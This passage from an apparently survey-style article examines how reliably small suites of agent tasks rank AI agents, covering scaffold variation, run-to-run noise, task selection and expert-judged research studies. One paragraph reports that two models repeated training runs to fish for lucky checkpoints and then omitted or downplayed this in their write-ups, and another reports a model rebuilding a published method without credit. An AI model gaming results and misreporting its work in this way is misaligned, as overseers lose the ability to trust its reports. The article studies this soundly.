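People chose the scaffolds on each leaderboard, usually pairing one general scaffold with one or two built for that benchmark, but Hardy and colleagues treat them as a random sample from a larger population. Of the 13 scaffolds, 11 appear on only one benchmark. Two or three scaffolds per benchmark are very few for estimating how much scaffolds vary. The 95 percent interval for scaffold agreement runs from 0.63 to 0.95 on CORE-Bench Hard and from nearly 0 to 0.58 on Online-Mind2Web. It is fairly safe to conclude that scaffolds matter, but the exact ceilings on reliability are uncertain.

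The formulas also assume that new tasks resemble the old ones and that the sources of variation are independent and normally distributed. They apply to the log-odds of success, a scale on which the step from 50 to 73 percent is as large as the step from 73 to 88. A ranking by ordinary percentages may be more or less reliable than the formulas predict.

Reliability depends on the models as well as the benchmark. If a leaderboard contains only the strongest models, M is small and reliability is low, even if every task is excellent. So the low values don't prove that the benchmarks are badly made. It also means that a benchmark that ranked the models of 2024 well may fail to rank those of 2026.

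The most important assumption for the dispute over small suites is that the graders are right. Hardy and colleagues took the recorded pass or fail for each run as given. If a grader wrongly fails every model on a task, the task looks hard in their analysis. If some models consistently take a shortcut that others don't, their extra passes count as a real difference in ability, and reliability may even rise. CORE-Bench Hard, with its original 45 tasks, had the highest reliability of the nine benchmarks, but Nadgir and colleagues found errors or shortcuts in 31 of those tasks.

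Leaked answers could have a similar effect. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, other researchers found that an official τ-bench scaffold gives the model worked examples that overlap with the airline test tasks. Hardy and colleagues' τ-bench Airline data include a scaffold that supplies worked examples. If those examples raised scores, the analysis counted the increase as a genuine strength of the pairs that used the scaffold. Hardy and colleagues warn that a benchmark can be reliable without being valid.

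Repeated grading can measure the random part of a grader's errors, but it cannot reveal a mistake the grader makes every time. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) used a language model to grade the same runs three times, and the agents' scores varied with a standard deviation of just under 1 point. Rerunning the agents produced about as much variation.

### Choosing tasks by their past results

A benchmark's operator can use past results to decide which tasks to keep instead of adding more. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested a rule of keeping only the tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of past agents solved. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, cannot help to rank them. In a standard statistical model of test questions, the information that a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 when p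 is 50 percent, 0.21 at 30 percent, and less than 0.05 at 5 percent.

Ndzomga selected tasks using one group of agents, then checked whether the shorter benchmark ranked other agents in the same order as the full one. Across seven benchmarks, this method removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks, and the rank correlation averaged between 0.93 and 0.95, depending on which agents were held out. Cutting CORE-Bench Hard from 45 tasks to about 15 gave a correlation of about 0.90 and would save about $44 on a typical $66 run. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.78, and the worst reached only 0.59. Choosing the hardest tasks was the worst method overall, because most agents failed all of them.

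Predictions of the full score were much less robust than predictions of rank. Ndzomga measured score predictions with R², the share of the variation in full scores that a prediction explains. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² averaged 0.90 when the test held back one agent at a time, but only 0.65 when it held back every agent that used a particular scaffold. The rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. A new scaffold may raise most agents' scores by similar amounts, which preserves their order but changes how scores on the selected tasks relate to full scores. Hardy and colleagues similarly estimated that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and that the reliability of scores was close to zero on several.

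Ndzomga's stable rankings are compatible with the low reliability that Hardy and colleagues found for models, because the two analyses rank different things. Ndzomga ranks combinations of model and scaffold, comparing each with its own result on the full benchmark. Hardy and colleagues also found that rankings of fixed combinations are very reliable.

The rule works only if 5 to 15 agents have already attempted the full benchmark and enough tasks are of medium difficulty. It failed on SciCode because only four of the 65 tasks were of medium difficulty. The selected tasks also become outdated as agents improve, so Ndzomga recommends occasionally running the full benchmark to check the selection.

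Unlike suites that experts curate by hand, these subsets can be built without anyone looking at the tasks, because the rule uses only pass rates. If an easy task has a grader that rejects half of all correct answers, about half the agents will pass, and the rule will keep the task as one of the most informative. The rule will also discard a sound task that no current agent can solve, even though that task may be valuable a year later. Ndzomga measures success by agreement with the full benchmark, so a subset can get a perfect mark while reproducing the full benchmark's errors.

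Ndzomga argues that rankings are easier to defend than scores because many distortions shift or stretch all the scores together and leave the order unchanged. That argument does not apply to shortcuts that only some agents take.

People who build a new suite of 15 tasks have no past results to use in choosing them, so Ndzomga's random subsets are a closer guide to what they can expect than the selected ones. For CORE-Bench Hard, the random subsets' agreement with the full ranking ranged from fairly poor (0.59) to very good (0.91), depending on which tasks were included.

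Selection may matter less on other benchmarks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a 40-task subset with five tasks for each of eight abilities. This subset ranked agents little better than any other balanced set of 40, though it estimated the full score more accurately. Covering every ability equally may already provide most of the benefit for rankings.

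### How much scores vary from run to run

The leaderboard records rarely include two runs of the same agent on the same task, so Hardy and colleagues could not separate random variation between runs from the remaining variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the variation between runs directly. They ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two randomness settings ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs.

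When nothing changed between runs, an agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the models to always choose the most likely next word did not remove the variation, because small rounding differences in the computation can still change a word. In one case, two runs had identical text for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) before one continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source code more broadly. The first run put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

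Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many full runs of the benchmark each agent needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of Δ points. If σ is the standard deviation between runs,

runs per agent = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference requires 9 runs, and a 1-point difference requires 36. Many published improvements are of this size and are based on a single run.

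The formula doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Under Miller's assumptions for paired comparisons, that choice alone gives the difference between two agents a standard error of about 1.3 points. Even with unlimited runs, the smallest difference that could be reliably detected for such tasks in general is about 3.6 points. Nine runs can therefore establish that one agent is 2 points better on SWE-bench Verified, but not that it is better at repairing software in general.

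Repeated runs are still often worthwhile. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) examined a very large number of model pairs and found that when both models answered the same questions, the variation between runs was usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions.

Scores on a small suite vary more between runs, so detecting a difference between agents takes more runs. If agents are equally erratic on each task, a 20-task suite has a standard deviation between runs of about 7.5 points, five times that of a 500-task suite. Detecting a 2-point difference on the 20 tasks would take about 220 runs per agent. That is about 4,400 task attempts, almost as many as in nine runs of the 500-task suite. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports two tests of the same model in which most benchmark scores changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but the score on a 50-task benchmark changed by about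 11.

### What 65 tasks could resolve

*DeltaScience*, with 65 scientific tasks, falls between the very small suites and the large benchmarks. It tested 11 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each task, for a total of 3,575 runs. One model, HY4, ran in two scaffolds, so we can separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. HY4 scored 38.3 out of 100 with DSH and 27.3 with CodeBuddy.

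The 95 percent intervals for DSH (30.0 to 46.9) and CodeBuddy (20.5 to 34.8) overlap. If the scores were independent, the 11.0-point difference would have an interval of about −0.1 to 22.1, which does not quite rule out chance. Comparing the scores task by task gives an interval of 6.7 to 15.4 points. DSH did better on 42 tasks, CodeBuddy did better on 10, and they tied on 13. The paired interval is much narrower because the two sets of task scores were strongly correlated, at about 0.86 as implied by the published intervals.

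Part of the gap came from time limits. CodeBuddy ran out of time or failed with an error in 15 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for DSH. Among the runs that finished, DSH still led by 8.6 points, although the two scaffolds may have finished different tasks.

The width of the paired interval suggests that 65 tasks would reliably detect a difference of about 6 points between two scaffolds that use the same model. If results varied as much from task to task, a 20-task suite would reliably detect a difference of about 11 points, so it would have had roughly an 80 percent chance of finding this effect. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 100 tasks. Results are usually less correlated between agents that use different models. At the average correlation of 0.60 between agents in *DeltaScience*, the smallest difference that 65 tasks can reliably detect rises to about 9 to 11 points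 for most agents.

The suite nevertheless separated 45 of the 55 pairs of agents, because their scores ranged from 20 to 61. The top agents were harder to separate. GPT-6.2 Astra led GPT-6.2 Sol by 5.2 points, with both in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, but the interval for that difference runs from 0.0 to 10.5.

*DeltaScience* also concludes that changing the scaffold matters more than changing the model, since changing the model within a fixed scaffold produced gaps of only 5 to 6 points. That comparison rests on one model in two scaffolds and three pairs of models that were fairly close in ability. The largest gaps on the leaderboard involve the GPT-6.2 models, which ran only in Codex. No other model ran there, so we cannot tell how much of their lead came from the models and how much from the scaffold. Adding tasks would not separate the two effects, but running another model in Codex, or GPT-6.2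 in another scaffold, would begin to separate them.

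## Studies that use only a handful of long research tasks

An agent can attempt most of *DeltaScience*'s 65 tasks within a day. Open research questions, however, can take people months, and an expert may need days to judge a single answer. Studies of these questions therefore use very few tasks, sometimes only one, and rely on realistic goals, expert judges and close reading of what the agent did.

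### Two unpublished papers and their original authors

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The papers' authors then graded the agent's work as if it were a conference submission, a method the team calls shadow evaluation. The agent could not look up or remember the answers because they had not been published.

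Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. The first was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The second was how to build an alarm for when new data reduce the accuracy of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. For each question, the agent had $3,000 for model fees, extra money for GPUs and full access to the web. The team extended the five-day deadline by one day, fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked the agent to rewrite its papers more clearly.

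On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personality paper a 2 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("strong reject"). Yet the agent had done all the engineering. It repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that it would get stuck in a loop of errors.

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

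- Poor judgement about what is publishable. The agent tested its ideas mainly on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.
- Uncreative responses to criticism. The agent's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agent mostly responded with caveats and narrower claims.
- Failure to start again. On the TabPFN question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm was possible.
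- Poor use of resources. Both runs ended with more than half of the model fees unspent.
- Forgotten instructions. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which would have led the conference to reject them without review.

To check whether the scaffold was to blame, the team repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. That agent made most of the same mistakes, but it used up the $3,000 too fast, in just over two days, whereas the first agent had spent too slowly. It also found a realistic dataset, which the first agent had barely used.

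### How much two failures can prove

Suppose an agent would succeed on a share p of all questions of this kind. The chance that it fails on n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible at 95 percent confidence:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For two questions, 0.05^(1/2) is 0.22, so the true success rate could be as high as 78 percent.

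| Independent tasks, none solved | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 59 | 5% |

Kirgis and colleagues made five runs, including two early trials, but the runs covered only two questions, so they don't lower the bound to the 45 percent in the table. Before the results, twelve collaborators' median forecast was a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept". At that rate, an agent would fail both times in 49 percent of such studies, so two rejections are little evidence that the forecast was too high. The grades are more informative than a pass or fail result because they show that both papers fell far short of acceptance.

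The same reasoning gives a lower limit on how common a failure is. If a mistake appears in both of two independent projects, its true rate is probably at least 22 percent, because a rarer mistake would appear in both less than 5 percent of the time. That limit is too high for the five failures above, because the team chose them after reading the logs, and someone who searches two long logs for anything they share will usually find something. It would be fairer to write the list first and then check it against new projects. The Codex run came close, but it reused one of the two questions.

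One case is enough to establish that something can happen. The logs show that an agent can manage days of experiments without a person fixing its code, and that it can abandon a good question too early. A developer can act on either fact without knowing how often it occurs. But two cases are too few to estimate that frequency, which is needed to forecast how many research projects agents could take over.

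### A single training method that the models had not seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, used only one task (Owen, 2026; summarised in Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. The study compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

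Owen and Bye report that Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement over an existing method, while Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's technique slowed training, so comparing the methods after equal training time lowered its share from a generous 35 percent to 15 percent. With only one task, this choice of comparison more than halved the result, whereas a similar choice for one task in a suite of fifty would hardly change the average.

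Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Someone reading the logs can establish this kind of misconduct from a single example, but a grader that looked only at the final score would have rewarded it.

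Newer models appeared before the study was finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra searched the supplied code for the name "SDPO" and got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is still difficult even for a model that knows it. This is useful evidence about implementation, but it doesn't show whether the models could discover SDPO, since they no longer had to.

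If some tasks in a large benchmark are contaminated, researchers can remove them and use the rest. Epoch AI had only one task, which stopped serving its original purpose within months, and any replacement has to be a new method that is absent from the training data of every tested model. Each new generation of models may therefore face a different task, which makes it harder to tell whether the models improved or the task was easier.

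### The average run and the best run

ResearchGym has five tasks in which agents try to beat the methods in recent conference papers. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran a GPT-5 agent three times on each task and divided its score by the score of the paper's own method, which the agent never saw. The average was 0.39 across all runs and 0.76 when only the best run on each task was counted.

Much of that gap comes from runs that produced no valid result. On the tokenizer task, only one run of three produced a valid result, which scored 0.49. Counting the other two as zero gives an average of 0.16. The best-of-three score is the relevant one for a user who can make three attempts and reliably pick the best. ResearchGym's agents had a grader for that purpose. In the open-ended projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, choosing the best result would take expert judgement.

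Even the best runs look better than they were, because the older methods supplied to the agent already scored close to the new ones. In a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best run scored 0.94, but the strongest supplied method scored about 0.99. The agent beat the supplied methods in only 1 of 15 runs.

In that run, the agent also beat the published method on a task about explaining predictions from time series, but only on the average of two measures. It scored 27 percent higher than the published method on one measure and 13 percent lower on the other, where it also scored below the older method. The run shows that an agent of 2025 could occasionally produce a competitive method. If the 15 runs were independent, one success would give a 95 percent Wilson interval of 1 to 30 percent for the success rate. However, the runs cover only five tasks,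 and the agent succeeded at least once on one of them, which gives an interval of 4 to 62 percent for the share of tasks with at least one success.

Five tasks are also too few to rank agents, even when the gap between them looks large. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 0.62 and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.24. The paired difference of 0.38 has a standard error of 0.17, which makes the gap 2.3 standard errors, but with five tasks it must exceed 2.8 to be significant.

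Garikaparthi and colleagues learned more by changing the conditions. When they gave the GPT-5 agent the central idea of the published method, it still scored below the older methods on the tasks it finished. In one case, its program never produced the artificial training data it was supposed to generate. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not help either. These results suggest that carrying out ideas was a bigger obstacle than having them, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found capable engineering and poor scientific judgement. The difference may be due to the newer model in the Kirgis study, or to which projects were chosen, since one study used only two and the other five.

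### How TasteVal measures the efficiency of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether a model can choose experiments well, separately from whether it can program them. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The first model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia GPU, or 120 hours have passed.

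There are eight tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. For the human comparison, 24 experts worked under the same limits and with the same programming model. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The score is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach a score / model's GPU hours to reach the same score

The comparison uses the final score of whichever side did worse. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passes after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model ends at a score that the expert passed after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and combined the results with geometric means, so multipliers of 2 on one task and 0.5 on another average to 1. They measured models far from human level against another model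 first, then converted the result.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37, which means it needed between 23 and 87 percent of the best expert's computing time. The whole interval lies above 1, which is fairly good evidence that the model was more efficient than the experts, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, because a model's multipliers often differ tenfold or more between tasks. The interval also doesn't account for the chance that two or three different experts would have set a higher or lower standard.

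Narrowing the interval to about 25 percent on either side of the estimate would take roughly nine times as many tasks. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, so 24 attempts cost about $220,000 and nine times as many would cost about $2 million. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282.

Jaffe and Sherburn also estimate that the best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Doubling every 3.0 months is a 16-fold increase in a year, but the interval for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which corresponds to anywhere from about 130-fold down to about 5-fold. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's multiplier, because an unusual set of tasks shifts all the models' multipliers in the same direction.

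The acceleration depends on the choice of measure. Models' final scores relative to the expert's have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no significant change in pace. The two findings are compatible because progress on a task usually slows as the hours pass. Suppose an expert reaches 80 points in 10 hours and needs another 30 hours to reach 100. A model that finishes at 80 has a multiplier of 0.25, and one that finishes at 100 has a multiplier of 1. The second model's score is only 25 percent higher, but its multiplier is four times as high. The multiplier is more useful for estimating how much computing time a model saves, and the score is more useful for judging how good the final result is.

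The logs show that Fable 5.1 was worse than the strongest human experts at telling a real improvement from luck, which neither number measures. The experts began by checking how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

### Whom the agents are compared with

RE-Bench (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to compare agents and people on long research tasks under equal time limits. It has seven environments, including one where the task is to make a GPU program run faster, and 61 experts took part. With two hours per environment, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. A study with only one time limit would have missed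 that the ranking depends on the limit. In one environment, an agent wrote a faster program than any of the experts, which shows that agents can do this but not how often they do.

Later studies use very different human standards:

| Study | Human standard | Agent result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Experts, best of several attempts at longer limits | Best of several attempts |
| Garikaparthi and colleagues | Method from a highlighted conference paper | Average and best of three runs |
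| Owen and Bye | One published training method | Each model's best effort |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Best of at least two experts | Average of six runs |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Acceptance at a leading conference | One paper per question |

Most of these standards put the agent at a disadvantage. If an agent and three experts were equally good, the best expert would still beat a given run of the agent three times in four. PaperBench's human comparison has the same imbalance. A model that exceeds such a standard, as Opus 5.5 did in *TasteVal*, has therefore done more than match a typical expert. However, the experts could not use AI to plan or interpret their experiments, and many researchers now would.

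Published methods are an even more selective standard, because many research groups try to improve how models learn and rarely publish the attempts that fail. Sol achieved only 15 percent of SDPO's gain, but that doesn't show it did worse than a typical researcher would with the same 3,000 GPU hours. To find that out, Epoch AI would have to give several researchers the same task and count their failures too.

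METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them all to speed up the same training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the two models on that task. Adding participants would make the estimate more precise, but the result would still apply only to that task.

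### What expert judges can settle

The judges in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and co-authored the study that reported their verdicts. Any of these could have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the first two problems but reply that the papers were "unambiguously of poor quality" and that only someone who has worked on a question for months can judge an answer in depth. They released the reviews so that others could check them, but withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for the TabPFN question because the original study was still unpublished.

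The TabPFN review shows that a verdict can depend on what the judge was looking for. The agent produced an alarm that beat two existing ones on artificial data, but the assignment had asked for a method that exploited the special features of this type of model, and the agent's method did not. A judge who wanted any working alarm might have given it more credit, but probably not much, because the alarm did poorly on real data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial data and only 0.60 on real data.

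Blind reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Experts also disagree about which projects are worth doing. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and estimates that researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred choice 77 percent of the time. A single expert is therefore a poor guide to close decisions. The decisions on the two agent papers were not close, and the agent's own AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human judges.

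As a fair compromise, the original author and an outside expert could grade a mix of human and AI papers without knowing which is which. The author would recognise their own paper, so the human papers would have to come from other groups working on the same question. Such papers would be hard to find, because the question was chosen for having no published answer.

Experts can also find faults that automatic tests miss. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests in 38 percent of cases, but none of it was ready to use. Typical problems were missing tests, poor formatting and untidy code. Even the code that passed needed an estimated 20 to 30 minutes of repairs, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

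If the 18 tasks were independent, finding no usable results would put the true rate of usable results below about 15 percent. But the tasks came from only two projects, so they provide less information than 18 independent tasks would. There is stronger support for the finding that test results and expert judgement can differ, which METR's later and much larger study of software repairs confirmed. Maintainers in that study also judged human-written fixes, which is important because a strict judge can make any agent look unusable if there is no human work for comparison.

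### How the choice of cases shapes the answer

Opus 5.5 was more efficient than experts in *TasteVal*, while Opus 4.8 failed badly in the shadow evaluations. Opus 5.5 is the newer and better model, but the difference in tasks probably matters more, since Opus 4.8 also came close to the best experts in *TasteVal*, with a multiplier of 0.84. Every *TasteVal* task has a fast, reliable score for the agent to improve, whereas the agent in the shadow evaluations had to decide for itself what would count as progress.

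Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of that score by hiding it on four of their tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither fall is statistically significant with four tasks, but both are in the direction that would explain the conflict. They also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' chosen solutions and found that every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the experts' solutions, so *TasteVal* may not require that kind of originality.

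Kirgis and colleagues chose questions they considered typical of good experimental research, and warn that the results might not apply to more incremental work. They also disclose that members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have influenced how they chose the questions and read the logs. To limit this, they collected forecasts from colleagues with other views and reported disagreements about the cause of the failures. Some colleagues blamed a lack of creativity, and others blamed a tendency to cling to early conclusions. Two projects are too few to settle that disagreement, and the proposed remedies differ.

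Selection can also exclude the most relevant agents. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 because Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight *TasteVal* tasks. Stronger models have appeared since, and the results of the shadow evaluations don't set an upper limit on what those models can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November on real work from Epoch AI's staff and found that none met the organisation's standard for an employee. The test is realistic for Epoch AI but a weaker guide for a laboratory with different projects.

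## How development teams use small suites to make decisions

Many teams that develop agents use a few dozen tasks to decide whether a recent edit to a prompt or scaffold helped. The evidence that this works is mostly anecdotal. Companies that sell agents or testing tools describe what helped them, but they have not run experiments comparing teams that use small suites with teams that use large ones.

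### How many tasks a team needs

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as those described in bug reports and support requests. Anthropic argues that early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small sample can detect, so teams don't need to put off testing until they have hundreds of tasks, as some do. Mature agents improve in smaller steps and may need larger, harder suites.

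The statistics support this advice only for large effects. Under the usual assumptions, even a paired comparison on 50 tasks, with one run per task, reliably detects only differences of about 20 points or more.

Anthropic followed the same approach with Research, an agent in its Claude app that searches the web and writes up what it finds. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the team began with about 20 queries that represented real use. As an illustration rather than a measured result, it mentions that an early prompt change might raise success from 30 to 80 percent. On 20 queries, that is a rise from 6 successes to 16, or 3.7 standard errors even without pairing results by query, so the team would almost never miss it. A rise from 70 to 75 percent would be only one more successful query.

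Other practitioners suggest larger numbers. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) advise developers to read at least 100 records of real use to find out how their application fails. They say the set a team runs after each change often grows to 100 or more examples, because it should cover every important workflow and known failure. If a language model does the grading, they recommend checking it against 100 to 200 expert-labelled examples for each type of failure, which exceeds the total number of tasks in many suites.

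LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, argues that a small, well-labelled set "beats thousands of noisy but high-coverage evals". *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by two Google engineers (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), gives a practical reason for preferring targeted tests. Developers who run a large benchmark may see the overall score move by a few points and have no idea why, whereas a test of one specific behaviour shows them what changed.

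### Whether a task is sound

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on an attempt. The experts should also be able to do the task themselves. Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks such as building a Linux kernel, had tasks that might not meet this standard. If the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, and the grader checks only one folder, a correct script saved elsewhere can fail.

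Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution that passes every grader. This proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one correct answer, but they may still reject others, as the repairs to CORE-Bench showed.

A third warning sign is a leading model failing all of 100 runs, in which case Anthropic suspects the task before the model. A hundred failures put the true success rate below about 3 percent but don't show whether the task or the model is at fault. Terminal-Bench's history supports the suspicion. Version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, and afterwards, according to Terminal-Bench (2026), there was no task that every agent failed. Suspecting the task first is less safe for research tasks, which may just be too hard.

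A suite of sound tasks can still be one-sided. If every task rewards searching the web, the team may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Anthropic therefore tested Claude on questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and on questions that don't, such as who founded Apple.

### A decision on thirty tasks

Suppose a team runs the old and new versions of its agent once on each of 30 tasks. The table shows two possible outcomes. "Fixed" tasks are those that only the new version solves, and "broken" tasks are those that only the old version solves. The intervals use the Bonett-Price method.

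| | Fixed | Broken | Unchanged | Change in score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 8 | 1 | 21 | +23 points | +3 to +41 | 0.04 |
| Edit B | 4 | 2 | 24 | +7 points | −11 to +23 | 0.69 |

The p-values come from the sign test, which ignores the unchanged tasks and treats each changed task as a fair coin toss. Nine tosses have 512 possible outcomes, 10 of which include at least eight heads. Doubling the count to include eight or more tails gives 20/512, or about 0.04. For Edit B, six tosses have 64 possible outcomes, 22 of which include at least four heads, and doubling gives 44/64, or about 0.69.

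The team should keep Edit A after reading the logs of the nine tasks whose results changed. The eight new successes might depend on a shortcut, and the one new failure might come from a side effect that is easy to fix. Rerunning the failed task several times would show whether the new version fails it more often. The size of the gain is still uncertain, so the team shouldn't promise users 23 points.

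The team has not shown that Edit B helps, or that it is harmless. Six changed results could easily be luck. If the agent has an even chance of passing ten of the 30 tasks and always gets the same result on the rest, two runs of the same version will differ on about five tasks. If Edit B really fixes two tasks for every one it breaks, and one result in five changes, as here, the team would need about 340 tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit.

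Few teams can do that, so they have to decide on other grounds. They can run the 30 tasks several more times, which at least shows whether the edit helps on those tasks. They can also read the six logs to see whether the edit affected the result, or write new tasks for the problem the edit was meant to solve. If they still can't tell whether it helps, a sensible default is to keep an edit that makes the agent simpler or cheaper and undo one that makes it more complicated.

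Simplifying an agent brings a different risk, because the team hopes to find no difference in performance. *How We Benchmark Deep Agents* (Hollon and Chase, 2026) describes how LangChain tests its open-source scaffold, Deep Agents, on three sets of 82, 30 and 30 tasks. The team runs each task several times. For quick checks, it uses a fixed subset of mostly hard but solvable tasks, which is about eight times faster and six times cheaper to run than the full set. The team planned to use the results to help decide whether to remove the scaffold's to-do list and shorten its main prompt.

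With one run on each of the 142 tasks, a measured difference of zero could still mean a real loss of about 8 points under the usual assumptions. Repeated runs narrow the range of plausible losses. A team deciding whether to remove a component should first set the largest loss it would accept, then remove the component only if the range excludes anything worse.

### Errors from memory and time limits

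Adding tasks to a benchmark cannot correct for differences in the computers that run them. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model and scaffold on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings, which ranged from stopping a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources to setting no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, a difference that chance would produce less than 1 percent of the time.

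Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent. The success rate hardly changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points because the agent could use methods that need more memory. In one statistics task, some models began by installing large software libraries and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory.

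A second experiment used 227 software repairs from SWE-bench, each run ten times. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times as much memory. Anthropic gives no margin of error for that figure, but a smaller effect than in the first experiment is plausible because these repairs need less memory. The company advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points unless the agents' resources were documented and matched.

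On a 30-task suite, 6 points is less than two tasks, so random variation would usually hide an error of that size. On a 1,000-task suite, the same error could be mistaken for a real difference. A larger suite is therefore worth paying for only if the team also controls the computing conditions, which for a comparison of two versions means running both on identical machines at about the same time.

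Time limits can matter even more. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. Under the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, a simple scaffold made for the benchmark. When the team allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap closed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mostly made the models faster, which is much less useful to a researcher who can leave an agent running overnight than to a customer who is waiting.

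### Tuning an agent to its own test

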